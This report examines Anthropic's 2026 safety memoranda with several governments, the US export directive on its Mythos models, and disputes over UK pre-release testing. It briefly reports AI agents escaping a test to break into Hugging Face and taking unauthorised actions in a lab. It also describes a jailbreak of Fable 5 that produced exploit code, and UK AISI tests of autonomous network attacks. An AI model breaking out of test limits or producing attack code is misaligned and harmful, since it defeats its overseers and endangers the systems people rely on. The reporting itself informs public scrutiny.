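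The projects seem worthwhile. An ANU team is using Claude to analyse genetic sequences in rare diseases. Researchers at Garvan and Murdoch want to automate the genetic analysis that delays diagnosis for children with rare conditions, and Murdoch will also look for ways to treat childhood heart disease. ANU's School of Computing is building Claude into new courses, so some of Australia's future programmers will learn to program with Anthropic's product. In the same week, Anthropic offered credits of up to US$50,000 each to eligible start-ups in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Anthropic could have provided all of this without signing the memorandum.

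### South Korea

The Korean memorandum grew out of worry about Anthropic's model Mythos. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had discussed cooperation with Amodei at a summit in India in February. When officials met Anthropic in Seoul in May, they mainly discussed Mythos and how it might affect the country's computer security. The ministry asked Anthropic to share information so that South Korea could fix vulnerabilities before attackers used them, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026). The ministry was also considering joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving approved organisations access to Mythos for cyber defence.

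The Ministry of Science and ICT signed the memorandum in June, days after a US export control directive cut off Korean access to Mythos, as Hong (2026) reported in *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*. The exact day is slightly uncertain. DigitalToday (2026), citing the ministry's statement, reported that the ministry announced the signed memorandum on Wednesday 17 June, while OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties* (2026) dates the signing to 18 June. The ministry is the better authority, and the later date may come from Anthropic, which on 18 June added the memorandum to its post about its new Seoul office.

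In that post, Anthropic (2026) listed two kinds of work: evaluating the safety of its models in Korean with the Korea AI Safety Institute, and exchanging information on cyber threats that involve AI. Testing in Korean is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language where it has had less safety training. A Korean institute is also better able than a Californian company to notice when an answer is harmful for reasons specific to Korea.

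Unlike the company's account, the ministry's includes red-team evaluations of autonomous AI agents and work on finding vulnerabilities with AI, including in the financial sector. In Australia, by contrast, the company had announced more than the government signed. Without the signed text, it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic agreed to red-team tests of its agents or the ministry only hoped for them. Neither side mentioned access to models before release.

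Anthropic also promised access to Claude for up to 60 researchers in the National AI Research Lab, a consortium of four Korean universities, to support research on AI safety, evaluation and other advanced AI topics. It announced this separately from the memorandum, in a post mostly about Korean customers.

In the same week, South Korea also agreed with OpenAI to develop a way of assessing AI safety that reflects the Korean language and society, according to Bernama's *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country To Forge AI Security Alliance With OpenAI* (2026). It already had arrangements with Nvidia and Google DeepMind. The ministry also had motives besides safety. Lee Do-gyu, a senior official who met Anthropic after the signing, called the next two or three years of the AI market a "huge showdown" and expected the cooperation to drive Korean innovation.

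### Singapore

Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Chng, the top civil servant at Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), signed the last of the six memoranda at the opening of the company's Singapore office. According to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026), the memorandum provides for technical exchanges with the country's safety institutions on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Anthropic also offered Economic Index data and help with skills. Other parts cover research on how people adopt AI and its use by businesses and government.

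Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said the memorandum covers testing and evaluation but gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Unless Anthropic arranges otherwise, Singapore's testers will therefore examine models that customers are already using. To his credit, Sellitto was unusually clear about this limit, and the Australian announcement would have been better with a similar sentence.

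Sellitto also said the company would share information about incidents with governments "as quickly as we responsibly can". He was responding to a recent call from K. Shanmugam, a senior minister, for AI companies to report cyber incidents promptly. Several had occurred that year, including one in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Sellitto's promise sets no deadline, and Anthropic decides how quickly it can responsibly share the information.

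Anthropic's safety work with Singaporean institutions began in 2023, before the memorandum, and included a project that tested its models for harmful answers in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In the week of the signing, Anthropic held a session with Singapore's AI Safety Institute to train officials and people from civil society to evaluate models.

Singapore has the strongest known financial interest in Anthropic of any signatory. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in the company in September 2025, in a US$13 billion funding round. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that GIC led a US$30 billion round in February 2026. According to a Macquarie press release, GIC is also a partner in Anthropic's data-centre projects. The fund is introducing Claude in its own offices, and more than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the government's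 technology agency, use Claude Code.

The Singaporean state therefore owns a stake in Anthropic, buys from it and evaluates it. In October, when Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at up to US$2 trillion, a damaging evaluation from a Singaporean institute could have cost the country's own reserves money. There is no sign that GIC influenced the memorandum, and the institute's work cannot block a sale. But published results would do more than assurances to settle doubts about the institute's independence, and Constantin notes that what evaluators may publish is still undecided.

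The memorandum also came with no stated investment or jobs. OpenAI had signed one with the same ministry in May, and MDDI described that partnership as a commitment of more than S$300 million by the company. The partnership centres on an applied AI laboratory, for which OpenAI plans about 200 roles. OpenAI's money is for building products and training people, so the lack of a similar commitment does not make Anthropic's memorandum worse on safety. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that the government had also agreed with Microsoft in June to explore ways of testing the most advanced models.

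Singapore deliberately spread its partnerships across several providers. After the American directive in June, a member of parliament asked how the country would keep its access to the best models. MDDI (2026) replied that most users did not need them, that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, and that Singapore would work with several providers.

### Asia-Pacific offices, and India

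The Singapore office is Anthropic's fifth in the region, after Tokyo, Bengaluru, Sydney and Seoul. In Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore, the company signed a memorandum within days of opening each office. In Australia, it signed three weeks after TechRepublic's *Anthropic opens Sydney office to support AI growth in APAC* (2026) reported its plans for Sydney. This timing suggests the memoranda are partly a way of entering a market, though they may still be sincere.

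The offices do mostly commercial work. Anthropic planned for the Sydney office to support customers in Australia and New Zealand, including the Commonwealth Bank and the design company Canva. When the Singapore office opened, its 12 advertised jobs were in areas such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance, and Anthropic had no plans for research there. Mann said the company was working to bring its most advanced models "on soil" in Singapore, which presumably means running them on computers inside the country, but he gave no date.

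Anthropic's Bengaluru office, which opened in early 2026, is the only one without an accompanying national memorandum. Anthropic hired a managing director for India in January, a head of policy in April and a head of applied AI in August, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*. That month it also discussed a long-term partnership with the state of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru. The talks covered AI training, health care and keeping government data on servers inside the state, but The Pioneer's *Karnataka govt, Anthropic discuss long-term AI partnership across key sectors* (2026) reported no signed agreement.

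By early December 2026 no seventh government, including India's, appeared to have signed a comparable memorandum. Yet Anthropic was doing more with Indian agencies than with some of the governments that had signed one. It was helping the National e-Governance Division modernise how India builds online services for citizens, and helping CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, with cyber defence. On 3 December it announced a small laboratory, due to open in early 2027, where its engineers will work with government agencies, research institutions and charities, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026). By October CERT-In had also obtained Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted model, for controlled tests under an arrangement that Anthropic had not explained publicly, as Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets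 Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reported.

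## Foreign governments' access to Anthropic's strongest models in 2026

Foreign governments' access in 2026 depended on decisions by Anthropic and the US government, and it depended little on the memoranda. CERT-In obtained Mythos without a national memorandum, while Britain, which had signed the first one, did not get early access to a newer version in September.

### The British test of Mythos in April

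Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, on 7 April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its own tests of the model's hacking ability the same month, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the simpler of the two kinds of exercise it used, called capture-the-flag, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

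The harder exercise was a simulated attack on a company's network, which the institute calls "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might succeed more often.

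However, the simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about how it would handle industrial systems.

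The AI Security Institute reported that a later version of the Preview did better, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The institute noted that a model's abilities can improve sharply without a new release. A government that tests a model only once, before launch, may therefore have outdated results a few months later.

### The export control directive of 12 June

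By early June, several governments, including Japan's, wanted access to Mythos, and Anthropic planned to extend it to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Anthropic announced the wider access on 2 June, the day the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, says the order lets the US government see the strongest models before any other partner does. Developers take part voluntarily, and a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

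On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later.

It was an "is-informed" letter, by which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains the terms. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, anywhere in the world, and this included its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter cited two legal grounds:

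- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The department's regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considered this use of the law novel. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The second ground concerns particular countries, so it is an odd basis for a rule that also covers Canadians and Japanese. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

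The directive applied to foreigners, but Anthropic cut off all users. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The reasons for the directive

The letter did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop*, an unnamed administration official said another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had found a way around the safeguards. The administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

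The other company was Amazon. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic confirmed that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, but said the report was about Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

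Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim is specific, and Amazon or the government could easily check it. If the claim is correct, the jailbreak was a poor reason for a worldwide ban. The official's other reason is stronger, because a government that fears a model will find security flaws in its systems has an interest in delaying foreign access until it has fixed them, however good the model's safeguards are. That reason also applies to every later model that is better at hacking.

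### Allied reactions and the end of the directive

Several allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the directive "baffling", since the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China. Just Security pointed out that a week earlier the president had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which the US military depends, yet the government had now made Anthropic do much the same thing to American allies.

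European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in France that month. They did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

The government relaxed the directive in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The organisations that regained access were American operators or defenders of critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

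As concessions, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and made several promises to US agencies. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic promised the agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. No published memorandum gives a foreign government such a detailed promise of early access.

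Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about their access. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should have a part in the process "rather than having something that gets imposed". According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported in July, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed.

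### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received it for testing, though comparable American organisations had. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In June, Anthropic had named UK AISI among the outside testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before that model's release.

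Anthropic did not publicly explain the change. A Cabinet Office spokesperson did not criticise the company and told ITPro that the institute continued to work with its partners, "including Anthropic" (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The spokesperson added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before, and that no country could deal with these risks alone.

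On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two new models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's sources as saying that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The unnamed official had told Axios something similar in June.

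Defending the request, a senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with the British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American testers had finished with that model first. Customers already had Opus 5.5 when the request became public, so the institute had missed its chance to find faults before release.

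*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The next day Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its early access, and that he was "very confident" UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

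Much of what is known about these weeks comes from people who did not give their names:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The Financial Times; Anthropic did not comment |
| US developers are becoming protectionist | Unnamed British officials, in the Financial Times |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Unnamed sources, in Politico |
| American review comes first for every new frontier model | An unnamed senior US official, in Politico |
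| The US reversed its decision | The Telegraph |
| Britain will keep its early access | Narayan, on the record |

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The gap in access to Anthropic's models was longer, since Mythos 5.1 had come out more than five weeks before the reversal.

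### Whether Anthropic broke the British memorandum

Anthropic probably did not breach its memorandum with the UK by releasing one model without first giving it to UK AISI. The memorandum promises continued research with the institute but does not mention testing before release. Withholding one model did not end that research, which the government said was going on. Stopping all work with the institute would contradict the clause. British officials might still fairly complain that Anthropic went against the spirit of the agreement, because it was already giving the institute models before release when the parties signed, and the promise that joint work "will continue" led them to expect the same afterwards.

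Anthropic also had more choice in September than in June. The June directive was a legal order with penalties for disobedience, and no memorandum could have excused the company from it. The White House's later message was, by all accounts, a request. It is unclear whether the request covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks before Politico's report. Still, Anthropic had good reason to take the request seriously, because it had lost its best products for over two weeks in June.

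### Voluntary or compulsory testing

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 revived an old argument about whether governments should rely on companies to volunteer their models. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on this "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, an American review can't fully replace a British one. The British institute had also proved useful in August, when its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab.

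Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, was more pessimistic. He called the report on Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". In his view, the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset, so American officials could see foreign institutes that depend on early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad.

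A British law would address Newton-Rex's objection better than it would address McBride's. Parliament could forbid companies to sell untested models in Britain. But under the June directive, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to show the model to British testers, and without one, Britain would not have had access to the model. The law would have been more useful in September, because a company with a legal duty to British testers can more easily refuse an informal request from the White House. Even then, a law about models on general sale might not cover one like Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners can use.

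The EU's AI Office has a legal right of access, but the results so far are not very encouraging. The Office could not enforce that right until August 2026. At the beginning of July, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and said that the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but still did not have Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI can't punish anyone, so it may get more cooperation, at least when Washington does not object.

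Two days before the June directive, Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for several dangers, including cyber-attacks and loss of control of AI systems. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI would need legislation before it could compel companies to share models. They suggest that the institute rely less on early access, for example by helping to build a British industry of private testing firms. This seems a sensible precaution, but those firms would need access to the models too.

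In late November the institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they called this highly uncertain. They also wrote that companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

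Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the G20 to reach a deal on AI in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency, and he offered four principles to start the discussion. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. The principles do not yet give UK AISI a right to see any model. Byrne, a member of parliament who published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would accept his principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had become worried and thought governments should intervene.
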